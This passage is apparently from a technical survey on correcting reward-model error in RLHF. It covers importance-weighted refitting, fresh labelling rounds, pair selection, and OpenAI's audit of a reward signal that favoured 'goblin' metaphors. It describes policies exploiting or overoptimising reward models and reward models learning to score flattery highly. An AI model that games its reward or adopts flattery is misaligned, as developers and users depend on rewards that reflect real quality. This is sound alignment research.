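ω = π(winner | x)·π(loser | x) / (π₀(winner | x)·π₀(loser | x)),

and the new loss is

−(1/n) Σ ω · ln σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)).

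On average, this equals the ordinary loss on pairs drawn from π. With unlimited data, the fit therefore approaches the best reward model in the class for the current policy's responses, which removes the shift error described in the first section. With finite data and weights no larger than W, the excess loss on pairs from π is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

4W × complexity + W·L·√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

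where L is the largest possible loss on one pair and the complexity term is of the same kind as in the connectivity bound. For best-of-16, W is 16² = 256, because each response can be up to 16 times as likely as before. If the complexity term shrinks like 1/√n, the same guarantee takes 65,536 times as many pairs as it would without weighting. The method reduces misspecification error on the new responses at the price of more estimation error.

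Ackermann and colleagues train the policy in stages. After each stage they refit the reward model with new weights and measure the KL penalty from the current policy instead of the original one. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model as the oracle. These are the shares of responses that it preferred to the dataset's reference responses:

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Corrected, three stages |
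|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. The 28-point gain in the second row is partly due to a weak baseline, since DPO reached only 64.8% there. In a separate test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

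Importance weighting may contribute little to this. To control the variance, Ackermann and colleagues raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so almost all pairs counted about equally when the reward models were refitted. In an ablation with a single run per method, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing only the reference point of the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Across three runs in the main experiment, results for the same method had a standard deviation of about 2 to 3 points, so the full method's advantage over changing only the reference point could be small or absent. Weakening the ordinary KL penalty also helped, but not as much as the full method. A more direct test of importance weighting would refit the reward model with all weights equal.

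They used the full weights only in a toy problem with two-dimensional actions. There the corrected reward model stayed accurate near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum in three stages, while ordinary training stalled. This supports the mechanism, but the weights vary far more for whole paragraphs of text. The method also needs the original policy's probability for every response in the data, so it does not suit datasets whose responses come from unknown or inaccessible models.

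### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

Instead of reweighting old pairs, a developer can pay annotators to compare responses from the current policy. A standard approximation for importance weighting shows how many old pairs, with full weights, carry as much information as one new pair:

| Current policy | KL divergence | Old pairs per new pair |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.64 nats | 5 |
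| Best-of-16 | 1.84 nats | 68 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.17 nats | 1,040 |

Reweighting the old preference data can be worthwhile after a small change in the policy, but new labels soon become a better use of money as the policy changes further. If the old data contains no example of a new exploit, reweighting it cannot reveal the exploit, whereas annotators may see it in the new responses.

Experiments by Wolf and colleagues suggest that training on newer responses helps even without the extra data that repeated rounds bring. One variant trained each reward model only on the latest round's labels, so the dataset never grew. After one round, the policy's gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive there, even with this variant. The advantage of pooling labels from all rounds was clearest between 50 and 200 nats.

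New labels work less well if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, partly because its responses had lost variety. Starting from a point between the previous round's initial and final policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Stopping each round early and restarting from the original policy is therefore safer when the labelling budget is small.

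A developer must also decide which responses to label. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose feature difference the existing pairs cover least. They measure uncertainty as in their pessimistic score, but choose uncertain pairs instead of avoiding them. The usual equivalent for neural networks is to choose pairs by ensemble disagreement, although Afrin and Shihab note that a 2022 study of language reward models found this no better than choosing at random. In Wu and colleagues' theory of repeated labelling, pairs don't have to be selected for uncertainty. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and the total shortfall in penalised value grows only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

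New labels don't correct reward model errors that come from annotators' biases. If annotators prefer flattery, each round of labels further trains the reward model to score flattery highly.

### Monitoring for unexpected habits

Even with these corrections, a developer needs to monitor what the policy writes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that no evaluation had caught. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its responses for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increase did not seem alarming at the time, but it was larger with GPT-5.4.

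The metaphors were concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the model. This setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses had about 78 times as many mentions on average as other responses. To find out whether training had encouraged the habit, OpenAI took outputs generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and compared them with outputs for the same task without either word. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

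Comparing outputs for the same task removes differences between prompts, such as fantasy games naturally involving more goblins, but outputs that mention goblins may also be more playful in other ways. Replacing only the creature word and scoring the output again would test whether the word itself affects the reward. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the extra reward was. The smallest number of datasets that could produce this percentage is 21, with 16 favouring creature words. If the datasets were independent, a signal with no preference would favour creature words in at least 16 of 21 about 1.3% of the time.

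OpenAI attributes the problem to having unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. It does not cite finite preference data as a cause or describe the signal as a reward model fitted to comparisons. A reward for playful language could favour goblins however much data it was based on, so the case is evidence of a flawed reward but not of estimation error. The audit is useful either way, because a developer can run it without knowing the cause.

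This kind of check requires someone to suspect a particular feature. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and asked for the first check to include them. A developer could instead test every common word automatically, but testing 10,000 words at the 1% level would produce about 100 false alarms, so the developer would need to confirm any finding on new outputs.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where it was rewarded. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, and OpenAI found many examples in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggests a feedback loop in which a rewarded habit appears in more outputs, some of which then become training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before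 staff found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.
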